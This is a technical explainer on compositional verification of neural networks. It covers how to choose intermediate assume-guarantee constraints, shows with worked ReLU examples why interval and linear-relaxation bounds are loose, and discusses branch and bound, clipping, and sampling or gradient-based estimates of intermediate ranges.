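# Choosing intermediate constraints for compositional verification of neural networks

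## What it means to verify a network in parts

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a given set. Verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, can handle small and medium-sized networks but often run out of memory on deep ones. One remedy is compositional verification, which divides the network into consecutive parts, proves a statement about each part, and joins the proofs. A constraint on the values that pass from one part to the next links their proofs. A person or an algorithm must choose this constraint, and a poor choice can make a true property impossible to prove.

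### Networks, properties and answers

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of values from earlier layers, adds a constant and, in most layers, applies a simple nonlinear function. The usual function in verification research is ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero.

A verification problem consists of a network N, an input set X and an output property, which describes a set G of safe outputs. The goal is to prove that N(x) lies in G for every x in X. The most common example is local robustness. For an image classifier and a photograph it labels correctly, the input set contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the photograph's by at most a small amount ε, and the output property is that the correct class keeps the highest score. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues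 (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe one such benchmark on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. There ε is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. Even if each value could only stay the same or move one step up or down, there would be about 3^3072 images, too many to test one by one.

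A verifier can return three answers. "Proved" means that no input in X leads to an output outside G. A counterexample is a specific input in X that does. "Unknown" means that the verifier ran out of time or memory, or could not bound the outputs tightly enough to decide. Research papers often use terms from logic instead. The verifier checks whether the conditions describing a counterexample can be met, so "unsatisfiable" (unsat) means the property holds and "satisfiable" (sat) means the verifier has found a violation.

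Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof can't be checked so quickly, so its users have to trust that the verifier is sound, meaning that it never reports a false statement as proved. The field's annual competition reflects this in its scoring, which awards 10 points for a correct proof or valid counterexample and none for an unknown, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). One entrant, SobolBox, searches for extreme outputs by sampling and answers "unsat" when the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes those answers as high-confidence but unsound, since the search may have missed a violation.

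### Why depth exhausts memory

If a ReLU neuron's input is negative for some x in X and positive for others, the verifier has two cases to check, and k such neurons give up to 2^k combinations. Modern verifiers avoid most of this work by calculating with ranges and other approximations, and split a problem into cases only where the approximation is too coarse. They still need to store a description of the possible values across the layers, often for many cases at once, and the fastest tools keep it in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU).

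*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoVeNN, a compositional method that calls an existing verifier on each part of a network. The paper also tests how large a network existing verifiers can handle whole. The researchers trained residual networks, which are image classifiers built from repeated blocks, on CIFAR-10. They then ran two leading verifiers, αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT, on ten random local robustness properties per network, using a GPU with 24 GB of memory. With nine blocks, both tools finished every problem. αβ-CROWN proved eight properties and NeuralSAT nine, and the rest came back unknown. With 12, 18 and 36 blocks, both tools ran out of memory on all ten properties.

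Moving the problems that had failed on the GPU to the CPU, which can usually draw on more memory, did not help. The operating system killed the run, or a single pass of approximation took more than half an hour. These figures come from the researchers proposing the remedy and cover one family of networks, so nine blocks is not a general limit. But the network that failed was not large by everyday standards. CoVeNN's twelve-block test network has 38 layers and 230,000 parameters, although it has 627,000 neurons.

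For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues list 30 benchmarks with 553 networks and 3,618 verification problems, and GPUs with 16 or 24 GB of memory. The largest network, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters. Parameter counts can be misleading, though, because some of the VGGNet16 problems vary only one pixel, so the input set is very small. Depth has grown more slowly than parameter count. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, a long-standing benchmark, have 300 neurons in six layers, and the deeper of the two CIFAR-100 residual networks that Kaulen and colleagues describe has 19 convolutional and two linear layers. The vision transformers in the same collection have two and three layers, because their proposers shrank them to keep verification feasible.

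### The proof rule

Suppose that a cut divides N into a first part N1 and a second part N2, so that N(x) = N2(N1(x)). Let I be a set of values at the cut. The rule has two premises:

1. For every x in X, N1(x) lies in I.
2. For every z in I, N2(z) lies in G.

The conclusion is that N2(N1(x)) lies in G for every x in X. The proof takes two lines:

- Take any x in X and let z = N1(x). By premise 1, z lies in I.
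- By premise 2, N2(z) lies in G, and N2(z) is N2(N1(x)).

The set I is the intermediate assumption, which the first part must guarantee and the second part may rely on. This style of proof is called assume-guarantee reasoning and comes from software verification. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) traces it to Amir Pnueli, while Duong and colleagues credit a 1985 paper by Stark.

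In software, the rule can become more complicated. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, discuss systems in which two components depend on each other, so that each one's guarantee serves as the other's assumption. Such circular arguments need an extra induction to be sound. A feed-forward network avoids this problem because data flows through it in only one direction. The main challenge they describe still applies to such a network, which is finding suitable assumptions, "typically a difficult manual process".

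The rule extends to any number of parts. Let N1, ..., NK be consecutive parts, set I0 = X and IK = G, and choose assumptions I1, ..., I(K−1) at the cuts between them. Suppose that for each k from 1 to K, Nk maps every z in I(k−1) to a value in Ik. Every input in X is in I0, and if the value after k−1 parts is in I(k−1), then the value after k parts is in Ik. By induction, the final output is in G. Verifying a network in K parts therefore requires K proofs and K−1 assumptions.

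Verifying the parts separately can reduce the number of cases to check. If each of two parts contains 20 neurons that the verifier cannot determine to be active or inactive, the whole network has up to 2^40 combinations, about a trillion, while the separate proofs have at most 2^20 each, about two million in total. Real verifiers examine far fewer in either setting. Separate proofs also need less memory, because the verifier only has to hold one part at a time. However, the second proof has no access to the original input, and the only information it can use about the first part is what I contains.

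### What a usable assumption must satisfy

The two premises restrict I from opposite sides. Write N1(X) for the reachable set, the values at the cut that some input in X actually produces. Premise 1 holds exactly when I contains all of N1(X). Premise 2 holds exactly when I lies inside the set of cut values that N2 maps to safe outputs. A usable assumption has to fit between the two:

N1(X) ⊆ I ⊆ {z : N2(z) ∈ G}

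If the first premise holds for some I, it also holds for every larger set, while the second premise, if it holds for I, also holds for every smaller set. If I is too small, the first part can produce values outside it, and if I is too large, it includes values that the second part may map to an unsafe output. With more than two parts, the choice of one set affects the next. Enlarging I1 gives the second part more possible inputs, so I2 may have to grow too, and the effect can continue to the output.

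When the property is true, N1(X) itself satisfies both inclusions, so a usable assumption always exists and cutting the network loses nothing in principle. In practice, however, nobody can compute the exact reachable set of a large network, and a verifier needs constraints of a simple form, such as a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. There may be no constraint of the chosen form that fits between the two sets, or the search may fail to find one that does.

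The same condition explains why a counterexample for one part is not necessarily a counterexample for the whole network. If the verifier finds an x in X for which N1(x) lies outside I, the assumption was wrong, but the network's final output for x may still be safe. If it finds a z in I for which N2(z) is unsafe, there may be no input that produces z. CoVeNN therefore returns only "proved" or "unknown".

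### An example small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with a single input x between −1 and 0.8. Its first part has two ReLU neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and combines them into two values at the cut:

z1 = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
z2 = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The second part computes one number from z1 and z2, and the output property is that this number is positive. There are two versions:

- Property A: 1.2 − z1 > 0
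- Property B: z1 − z2 + 0.5 > 0

Direct calculation shows that both properties hold. When x is zero or positive, ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so z1 = x and z2 = x. When x is negative, ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x, so z1 = −x and z2 = x. Therefore z1 = |x| and z2 = x for every x. On the interval from −1 to 0.8, |x| is at most 1, so 1.2 − z1 is at least 0.2, with the minimum at x = −1. For property B, |x| − x is never negative, so the output is at least 0.5, and it equals 0.5 for every x from 0 to 0.8.

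In the (z1, z2) plane, the reachable set consists of two line segments, from (1, −1) to (0, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0.8, 0.8). One possible form of assumption for property A is z1 ≤ c. The first premise requires c to be at least 1, and the second requires c to be below 1.2, so c = 1.1 proves the property. With c = 0.9, the assumption is false, because x = −1 gives z1 = 1. With c = 1.3, the assumption is true of the first part but too loose for the second, because it allows z1 = 1.3, where the output is −0.1, even though no permitted input produces that value.

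The assumption z2 ≤ z1 works for property B because every reachable point satisfies it and it implies z1 − z2 + 0.5 ≥ 0.5. More generally, z2 − z1 ≤ c works for any c with 0 ≤ c < 0.5. Unlike the limit on z1 used for property A, this constraint relates the two neurons.

### Where to cut

The choice of I presupposes a cut, and not every place in a network is equally suitable. The second part must be able to compute its output from the cut values alone, which means that every path from input to output has to cross the cut. (Some researchers mean something else by decomposition: Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, divide a classifier into components responsible for different classes.)

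A plain chain of layers can be cut at any boundary between two layers. Residual networks need more care because each block contains a shortcut. In CoVeNN's test networks, a block sends its input h along a main path with two convolutional layers and a side path with one, then adds the results. A cut between the two main-path layers would have to carry the main path's intermediate result together with either h or the side path's output. A cut between two blocks carries only the sum, so the assumption has fewer dimensions to describe. Autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct it, are even more convenient to cut in the middle, where only the code passes through.

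CoVeNN chooses its cuts automatically. Duong and colleagues give four heuristics:

- Prefer cuts that coincide with the inputs of layers, because the resulting parts have input and output shapes that existing verifiers support well.
- Prefer minimum cuts, which reduce the dimension of I.
- Prefer cuts later in the network, because this reduces the imprecision in computing I.
- Prefer the largest parts that the underlying verifier can still handle, so that fewer parts need proofs.

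The last two favour a few large parts, and memory limits how large they can be. CoVeNN used three parts for the deepest network in the evaluation, which has 110 layers.

Until recently, VNN-LIB, the field's standard language for stating verification problems, had no direct way to refer to values at a cut. Version 1.0 allowed constraints only on the input and output of a single network. Version 2.0, which Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) define formally in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, lets users declare hidden values. The user gives the value a name, a numeric type and a shape, and identifies where it arises in the network file. A query can then constrain it like any input or output. Ladner and colleagues report that all regular-track benchmarks in the 2026 competition came with a 2.0 version, though tools fell back on the 1.0 version when a benchmark used constructs they did not support.

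In a compositional proof, the new declaration lets the user check premise 1. The user writes a query requiring that x lies in X and the hidden value lies outside I, and the answer "unsat" proves the premise. For premise 2, the user has to supply the second part of the network as a separate network with z as its input. This is because a hidden value in VNN-LIB always comes from running the network on some input, while premise 2 covers every z in I, including values that no input produces.

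Both queries should also use the same arithmetic. Many verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, although computers round when they run it. Roy and colleagues require users of VNN-LIB 2.0 to permit this real-number treatment explicitly by declaring the values as real. If the proof of premise 1 ignores rounding, the running network may pass on a value slightly outside I, which the proof of premise 2 does not cover.

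## Guaranteed bounds on intermediate values and why they are loose

A verifier can supply an intermediate assumption itself. Most verifiers calculate lower and upper limits on each neuron's value that hold for all inputs in X. The range between these limits is an outer bound, meaning that it contains every value the neuron can take and usually some it can't. The outer bounds at a cut form a box, a constraint that limits each neuron independently of the others. A box obtained this way always satisfies the first premise of the proof rule, because calculating the limits also proves that they hold.

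The second premise is harder to satisfy. CoVeNN first calculates a box for each part of the network in turn and tests whether the last box guarantees the output property. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* reports that these initial boxes are too coarse to prove the property in most cases.

A box can be too coarse because its limits are wider than the range of values each neuron takes. A more careful calculation can tighten the limits. But even a box with exact limits contains combinations of values that never occur, because it doesn't capture how the neurons vary together.

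### Interval propagation

The simplest way to calculate outer bounds is interval propagation, which works out the limits for each layer from the limits for the layer before. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx + b, and each input x_j lies between l_j and u_j. A positive weight makes its smallest contribution when its input is at the lower limit, and a negative weight when its input is at the upper limit. Let W⁺ be the matrix W with its negative entries replaced by zero, and W⁻ the same matrix with its positive entries replaced by zero. Then:

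lower limit of y = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
upper limit of y = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so a range [l, u] before ReLU becomes [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)] after it.

In the running example, x lies between −1 and 0.8, and the calculation has three steps:

1. The two neurons receive x, in [−1, 0.8], and −x, in [−0.8, 1].
2. After ReLU, their outputs lie in [0, 0.8] and [0, 1].
3. The sum z1 lies in [0, 1.8], and the difference z2 lies in [−1, 0.8].

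The range for z2 is exact, but the upper bound of 1.8 on z1 is loose, because z1 = |x| never exceeds 1. For z1 to reach 1.8, the first neuron would have to output 0.8, which happens only at x = 0.8, and the second would have to output 1, which happens only at x = −1. Interval propagation allows this combination because it doesn't track that both neurons depend on the same x. Property A requires 1.2 − z1 to be positive, but with a bound of 1.8 the verifier can guarantee only that this value is at least −0.6, so it can't prove the property.

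The method needs very little computation. According to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), computing all the bounds in a network takes as much work as evaluating the network four times. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) uses the method during training so that even these simple bounds are useful for the finished network. Ordinary training does not prepare a network in this way. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the method is still at the core of all recent leading approaches to training networks with provable robustness.

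The same paper writes the calculation in terms of the centre and radius (half the width) of each range, which shows more clearly how the error grows. The centre passes through the layer as an ordinary input would, and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The radii therefore add up even when the weights have opposite signs. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, half with weight 0.1 and half with weight −0.1, and the inputs always equal one another but can vary together over a range of radius r. The neuron's value is then constant, but interval propagation gives it a radius of 10r.

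### Linear relaxation

A better method keeps formulas for as long as possible before turning them into numbers. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, notes that carrying symbols through the layers and simplifying them produces more precise ranges. Additions and multiplications by weights are easy to carry symbolically, but ReLU is difficult because it follows a different formula on each side of zero.

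If a neuron's limits show that its input t is never negative, ReLU(t) = t, and if the input is never positive, ReLU(t) = 0. In both cases the verifier can use the exact formula. An unstable neuron has a lower limit l below zero and an upper limit u above zero, so the verifier can't tell whether it is on or off. Linear relaxation encloses the output of such a neuron between two straight lines:

αt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l), where α is any number from 0 to 1

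The upper line joins the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). ReLU bends upwards, so it lies below this line between l and u and meets it only at the two ends.

For the first neuron in the example, t = x, l = −1 and u = 0.8. For the second, t = −x, l = −0.8 and u = 1. The upper lines are:

ReLU(x) ≤ 0.8(x + 1)/1.8 = 0.444x + 0.444
ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 0.8)/1.8 = −0.556x + 0.444

Their sum gives z1 ≤ 0.889 − 0.111x. This expression is largest at x = −1, where it equals 1.0, so z1 is at most 1.0. The verifier can now guarantee a lower bound of 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 for property A, which is the true minimum.

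The lower lines require a choice of slope. If the two neurons have slopes α1 and α2, their sum gives z1 ≥ (α1 − α2)x. Equal slopes give the exact lower limit of 0, but α1 = 0 and α2 = 1 give z1 ≥ −x, which guarantees only z1 ≥ −0.8. That is a worse bound than interval propagation gives. Some verifiers therefore search for slopes that make the final bound as tight as possible.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, developed this approach into CROWN, the basis of the αβ-CROWN verifier. DeepPoly, another widely used method, rests on the same principle. To find an upper bound for a neuron deep in the network, CROWN works backwards:

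1. Write the neuron as a weighted sum of the ReLU outputs in the layer before.
2. Replace each ReLU that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each one with a negative weight with its lower line.
3. Combine the terms, so that the bound becomes a weighted sum of the ReLU outputs one layer further back.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, then calculate the largest value of the resulting linear formula on X.

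Combining terms before calculating any numbers lets contributions with opposite signs cancel. Zhang and colleagues reported that CROWN could bound a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one CPU core. CROWN proved robustness to input changes up to 26% larger than an earlier method could, which gave the upper and lower lines the same slope.

### How the error builds up

The result for property A is exact only because, in this example, both neurons reach their limits at the ends of the same interval, where the upper lines have no error, and z1 is also largest at one of those ends. Elsewhere the formula is far from exact. At x = 0, it allows z1 to be 0.889, while the true value is 0.

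With two inputs, the limits no longer coincide. Let x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and consider the sum

s = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

Both neurons have limits −2 and 2, so their upper lines are (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 and (x1 − x2 + 2)/2. These add up to x1 + 2, which gives an upper limit of 3, while the true maximum is 2. At x1 = x2 = 1, for instance, the neurons output 2 and 0, but the second upper line allows an output of 1. Interval propagation gives an even looser limit of 4.

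The error carries into the next layer. Suppose a neuron there receives s − 2.5. Its true input is at most −0.5, so it is always off. But the calculated upper limit is 0.5, so the verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable and allow for an output of up to 0.5 that never occurs. For an unstable neuron with limits −w and w, the upper line is w/2 too high at t = 0, so doubling the width of the range doubles this error.

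In a deep network the effect repeats from layer to layer. Wide limits at one layer give loose lines, which in turn give wide limits at the next layer and make more neurons there appear unstable. Cutting the network in two does not tighten these limits, because the second part starts from the limits the first part produced.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound reduces the error by dividing a problem into cases. If a bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits the problem and bounds each case separately, splitting again wherever a bound is still too loose. The property holds if the verifier can prove it in every case.

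Some verifiers split the input set. In the running example, a single split at x = 0 makes interval propagation exact. When x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron is off, so z1 lies in [0, 1]. When x is between 0 and 0.8, the second neuron is off, so z1 lies in [0, 0.8]. In both cases z1 is at most 1, so property A holds.

Other verifiers split on a neuron, handling the cases where it is off and on separately. Suppose the verifier splits the sum s on the second neuron. If that neuron is off, s = ReLU(x1 + x2), which is at most 2. If it is on, the limit is still 3, so the verifier also splits this case on the first neuron. Then s = 2x1 if both neurons are on and s = x1 − x2 if only the second is on, and neither exceeds 2. The three cases together prove the exact limit of 2. Splitting the input at x2 = 0 instead lowers the limit only from 3 to 2.67.

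Each open case needs its own limits and formulas, so splitting takes memory as well as time. Tighter bounds at the start reduce both, because each neuron they show to be stable halves the worst-case number of cases, so ten such neurons reduce it by a factor of 1,024.

### Tightening intermediate bounds during the search

Recalculating the bounds on all hidden neurons after every split would tighten them, because each case has a smaller set of possible inputs. But verifiers usually calculate these bounds once, at the start, and then improve only the bound on the output. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clip-and-Verify* that hidden neurons outnumber the relevant outputs by several orders of magnitude, so updating all their bounds takes more time than it saves. Their method, now part of αβ-CROWN, reduces the computation needed for the update by reusing formulas that the verifier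 has already calculated.

When the verifier assumes that a neuron is off, the neuron's lower linear formula, written in terms of the network's inputs, also has to be zero or negative. This gives an inequality that every input in the case must satisfy. When the verifier splits the input set instead, the formula for the output has a similar use. Wherever its lower bound is already positive, the property is proved, so only the remaining inputs need further work. The researchers use these inequalities in two ways:

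- Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains all the inputs satisfying the inequality. The verifier then evaluates its stored formulas on the smaller box, which can tighten the limits of every neuron.
- Complete clipping leaves the input box as it is and takes neurons one at a time. For each one, it finds the smallest or largest value of the neuron's formula among the inputs that satisfy the inequality.

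An example in the paper has inputs x1 in [−1, 2] and x2 in [−2, 1], and two neurons that receive z1 = x1 − 7x2 + 6 and z2 = 5x1 − x2 − 7. Their ranges are [−2, 22] and [−13, 5], so both are unstable. The verifier needs to show that the output is never negative, but its first lower bound is about −3.2. It then considers the case z1 ≤ 0, which requires x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ 5/7. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to these limits. On the smaller box, z2 is at most −2.7, so the second neuron is off, but the upper bound on z1 is still 2 and the output bound improves only to −2. Complete clipping finds the exact maximums, 0 for z1 and −3 for z2. Both neurons are then off, so the output is zero and the verifier has proved this case.

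Finding an extreme value under a linear inequality normally requires a linear programming solver, but complete clipping does not need one. To find the minimum of a·x + c on a box, subject to g·x + h ≤ 0, it adds β(g·x + h) to the formula for some β ≥ 0. The added term is never positive for inputs that satisfy the inequality, so the minimum of the new formula over the whole box is a valid lower bound. The best β gives the exact minimum, and the algorithm can find it by sorting candidate values. With several inequalities, it adjusts one β at a time and may not reach the exact minimum. In a comparison, one round took 0.0028 seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi, restricted to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy.

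The researchers tested the method on three competition benchmarks where verifiers usually split the inputs: the ACAS Xu networks, the lsnc neural controllers, and nn4sys, a set of networks used inside computer systems. For each method, the table lists the number of cases examined and the total time spent on the problems it verified.

| Benchmark | αβ-CROWN without clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
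|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million, 115 s | 92.4 million, 99 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

The largest reduction in the number of cases, 96% on lsnc, shortened the running time by only about a quarter, because each case takes longer to process. On nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of cases but took 80% longer than no clipping. The number of properties proved rose by one on ACAS Xu and stayed the same on the other benchmarks.

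The gains in coverage were larger on image classifiers, where the verifier splits on neurons. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, BICCOS, which extends the same verifier by adding further constraints during the search, proved 121 properties without clipping and 131 with it, out of at most 168 that could be true. Complete clipping finished the hardest test, a stability property of a simulated drone over a large range of states, in about 29 hours, while the other two methods ran out of time after three days.

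All these experiments verify each network as a whole. In a compositional proof, the intermediate assumption must cover every input in X, not just those in one case, so a single box at the cut must use the widest limits found in any of the cases.

### What a box forgets

Even exact bounds can fail to prove a true property, as property B shows. In the running example, the exact box is z1 in [0, 1] and z2 in [−1, 0.8]. The second part computes z1 − z2 + 0.5, whose minimum on this box is 0 − 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3, while the true minimum is 0.5. The value −0.3 occurs at z1 = 0, z2 = 0.8, which no input can produce because x would have to be both 0 and 0.8. Any box that contains all the reachable values also contains this point, so no box can prove property B.

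A verifier that handles the whole network avoids this difficulty because the two copies of ReLU(x) in z1 − z2 cancel, leaving 2ReLU(−x), which is never negative. Cutting the network and keeping only a box around z1 and z2 prevents this cancellation because the box doesn't capture how they are related.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) describes the same loss for networks made only of linear layers. For two layers with weights W1 and W2, the exact radius of the output depends on |W2W1|, the absolute values of the combined weights. Computing a separate box after each layer uses |W2||W1| instead, "thereby losing all relational information between variables". In the example, the two ReLU outputs have radii 0.4 and 0.5. Combining the layers gives these ReLU outputs weights of 0 and 2, so the final output has radius 1.0. Treating the layers separately gives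 both a weight of 2, which increases the radius to 1.8. The final output is centred at 1.5 in both calculations, so the lower limits are 0.5 and −0.3 respectively.

One solution is to add the constraint z1 − z2 ≥ 0 to the box, which is enough on its own to prove property B. To prove this constraint for the first part, the verifier can treat z1 − z2 as an extra output, as it already does when comparing the scores of two classes. In the second part, the verifier can use the constraint through the calculation behind complete clipping. Adding z2 − z1, which is now at most zero, to the output formula leaves exactly 0.5, so the output is at least 0.5.

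Another solution is to keep several boxes. Splitting the inputs at x = 0 and x = 0.4 gives three boxes at the cut. The output is at least 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 on them, respectively, so together they prove property B. If the method merges them into one box, as CoVeNN does to keep the assumption compact, the guaranteed lower bound returns to −0.3. Keeping them separate means verifying the second part three times, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

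*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) describes two kinds of shape between a box and the exact reachable set. Polytopes can combine any number of linear inequalities, and zonotopes express the neurons' values in terms of shared variables so that the values can vary together. In the example, the smallest polytope around the reachable values is a triangle, given by z1 ≥ z2, z1 ≥ −z2 and z1 ≤ 0.889 − 0.111z2, and it is enough to prove both properties. The third inequality is the upper bound from linear relaxation, with z2 in place of x.

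These shapes take a lot of computation when a cut has many neurons. A box needs two limits per neuron, or 8,192 numbers for 4,096 neurons. Those neurons form about 8.4 million pairs, so if we constrained the difference between the neurons in each pair, even one constraint per pair would be far too many to prove separately. Methods that record ranges from data sometimes include such differences, but in a proof the verifier has to establish every constraint it uses. The verifier for the second part also has to accept input sets other than boxes.

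## Estimating intermediate ranges by sampling and gradient search

Running the first part of a network on actual inputs can underestimate the intermediate ranges, whereas outer bounds can overestimate them. The lowest and highest observed values are both reachable, so the range between them never extends past the true range, but other inputs may produce values outside it.

An estimated range can't prove the first premise of the proof rule, but it can refute an assumption, because an assumption is false if its box excludes an observed value. Verifiers similarly use sampling to look for counterexamples. *PEREGRINN* (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) describes a verifier that draws points uniformly from the input set and runs the network on them, stopping if any output is unsafe. An estimated range also shows how loose an outer bound could be, because a neuron's true upper limit lies between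 the highest value observed and the limit proved.

### Random sampling

The simplest estimate takes three steps:

1. Draw N inputs from X independently, usually from a uniform distribution.
2. Run N1 on each of them.
3. For each neuron at the cut, keep the lowest and highest values.

Each run gives a value for every neuron at the cut, so sampling needs no more runs for 4,096 neurons than for one.

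In the running example, suppose x is drawn uniformly between −1 and 0.8. The value z1 = |x| exceeds 0.8 only when x is below −0.8, which has probability 1/9. The chance that every draw misses this region is 31% for 10 draws and about 8 in a million for 100. Sampling works well for a simple function of one input.

For a neuron whose value varies continuously, there is an exact formula for how much a sample misses on average. Suppose one more draw follows the first N. All N + 1 draws come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest, and the last draw is the largest with probability 1/(N + 1). It is the smallest with the same probability. It therefore falls outside the range of the first N with probability

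2/(N + 1)

This is also the share of future draws that would fall outside the observed range, averaged over all possible samples. For a sample of 1,000, it is about 0.2%, whatever the distribution. Repeated values, such as zeros after a ReLU, can only lower it.

The formula gives an average, so an unlucky sample can miss more than 0.2% of the probability mass. This is a minor problem, since with 1,000 draws only about one sample in 2,000 misses more than 1%. A more serious problem is that the missing mass, however small, can include values far beyond the observed range.

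Three ReLU neurons are enough to build an extreme case. For x between 0 and 1, let the output be

ReLU(1 − 1,000,000·|x − 0.5|)

This function is zero except in an interval of width 0.000002 around x = 0.5, where it rises to 1. A sample of 1,000 uniform draws misses the interval with probability 99.8%, and the estimated range is then [0, 0] instead of [0, 1].

The formula also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. A verification problem has no distribution, and its property must hold even for inputs an attacker chooses because they are unusual.

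Finally, the formula applies to a single neuron, but a box limits many neurons at once. With 4,096 neurons and 1,000 draws, a new random input puts about eight neurons outside their estimated ranges on average. The box may therefore fail for most inputs, even though each of its 8,192 limits holds for about 99.9% of them.

### Why random samples miss the extremes

The error grows with the number of inputs. A neuron that adds up 300 independent inputs, each uniform between −1 and 1, has a true range of −300 to 300. Each input has variance 1/3, so the sum has variance 100 and standard deviation 10. The sum is close to normally distributed, and the largest of 1,000 normal draws is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The estimated range is therefore only about ±32 with 1,000 samples and about ±49 with a million.

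A draw can reach even half the maximum only if the inputs are high together. The chance that a single draw reaches 150, half the maximum, is below 10^−16 by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent values. Sampling covers a smaller share of the true range as the number of inputs grows, because the range grows in proportion to that number while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. For a sum of 3,072 inputs, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, 1,000 draws cover about 3% of the true range.

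Setting each of the 300 inputs to either −1 or 1 with equal probability helps a little. The standard deviation rises to 17.3, and 1,000 draws reach about ±56. Lew and Pavone (2020), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, suggest concentrating samples near the limits in this way for some control problems.

Lew and Pavone's basic method, randUP, draws inputs at random, runs the system on them, and takes the convex hull of the results, the smallest convex set that contains them. In the running example, the hull keeps the relation z2 ≤ z1 that property B needs, because every sampled point satisfies it. They prove that the hull converges to the convex hull of the true reachable set as the number of samples grows, provided that sampling has a positive chance of landing in any open region that overlaps the reachable set. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and a hull from a finite sample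 may leave out reachable values.

A finite sample can give guaranteed bounds on a neuron's range if we know a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that the neuron's values at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. If every input in X lies within distance d of a sample, widening the estimated range by L·d on each side gives an outer bound. Lew and Pavone mention this option but note that tight values of L are hard to compute for neural networks. The number of samples is another obstacle. With 300 input coordinates, each ranging from −1 to 1, at least 2^300 samples are needed for every input to be within 0.5 of a sample in each coordinate.

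Recent theoretical work examines how many samples an estimate requires. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) studies systems that evolve over time, and its main argument covers the reachable set with small balls:

1. Choose a finite set of M points such that every reachable point is within r/2 of one of them.
2. Draw samples until the ball of radius r/2 around each of these points contains at least one.
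3. Every reachable point is then within r of a sample.

If each of the M balls has probability at least p, then ln(M/δ)/p samples are enough to place at least one in every ball with probability at least 1 − δ. In high dimensions, p is tiny. For a uniform distribution over an n-dimensional set, halving the radius r divides the probability of a ball by about 2^n.

The paper also proves a lower bound by constructing two systems whose reachable sets differ by more than 2r but whose samples mostly come from the same distribution, so a moderate number of samples isn't enough to distinguish them reliably. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) proves a lower bound for every estimator that uses independent samples of the final states, so processing the same samples in a more sophisticated way can't avoid it. Both bounds are for worst cases, so an ordinary network may be easier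 to sample. Neither applies to methods that use earlier results to choose the next input.

### Projected gradient search

One such method is gradient search, which uses the gradient of a neuron's value with respect to the input to determine how the value changes when each input moves slightly. For the sum of 300 inputs, every component of the gradient is 1, so raising any input raises the sum. A search that raises every input to its upper limit reaches exactly 300, and one that lowers every input to its lower limit reaches −300.

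For a neuron at the cut, projected gradient search has these steps:

1. Choose the neuron and a direction, upwards to find its maximum or downwards to find its minimum.
2. Choose a starting input x in X.
3. Run N1 on x and calculate the gradient g of the neuron's value by backpropagation, the method that also supplies gradients during training.
4. Replace x with x + ηg when searching upwards or x − ηg when searching downwards, where η is the step size.
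5. Project x back into X. If X is a box, this means setting any input that has passed a limit to that limit.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a fixed number of times, recording the best value found.
7. Restart from other inputs and keep the best value from all the runs.

A common variant uses only the sign of each gradient component, so that all inputs move by the same amount. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single such step. In a local robustness problem, a step of size ε from the original image reaches a corner of the input box if no gradient component is zero.

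Gradient search takes more computation than random sampling because each neuron needs two searches. With d neurons, R starting points and T steps, the method calculates 2dRT gradients. For 4,096 neurons, ten starting points and 50 steps, that is about 4.1 million gradients, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through N1. The searches are independent, so a GPU can run them in large batches. An input found for one neuron may also extend the estimated ranges of others, because the forward pass calculates every neuron's value.

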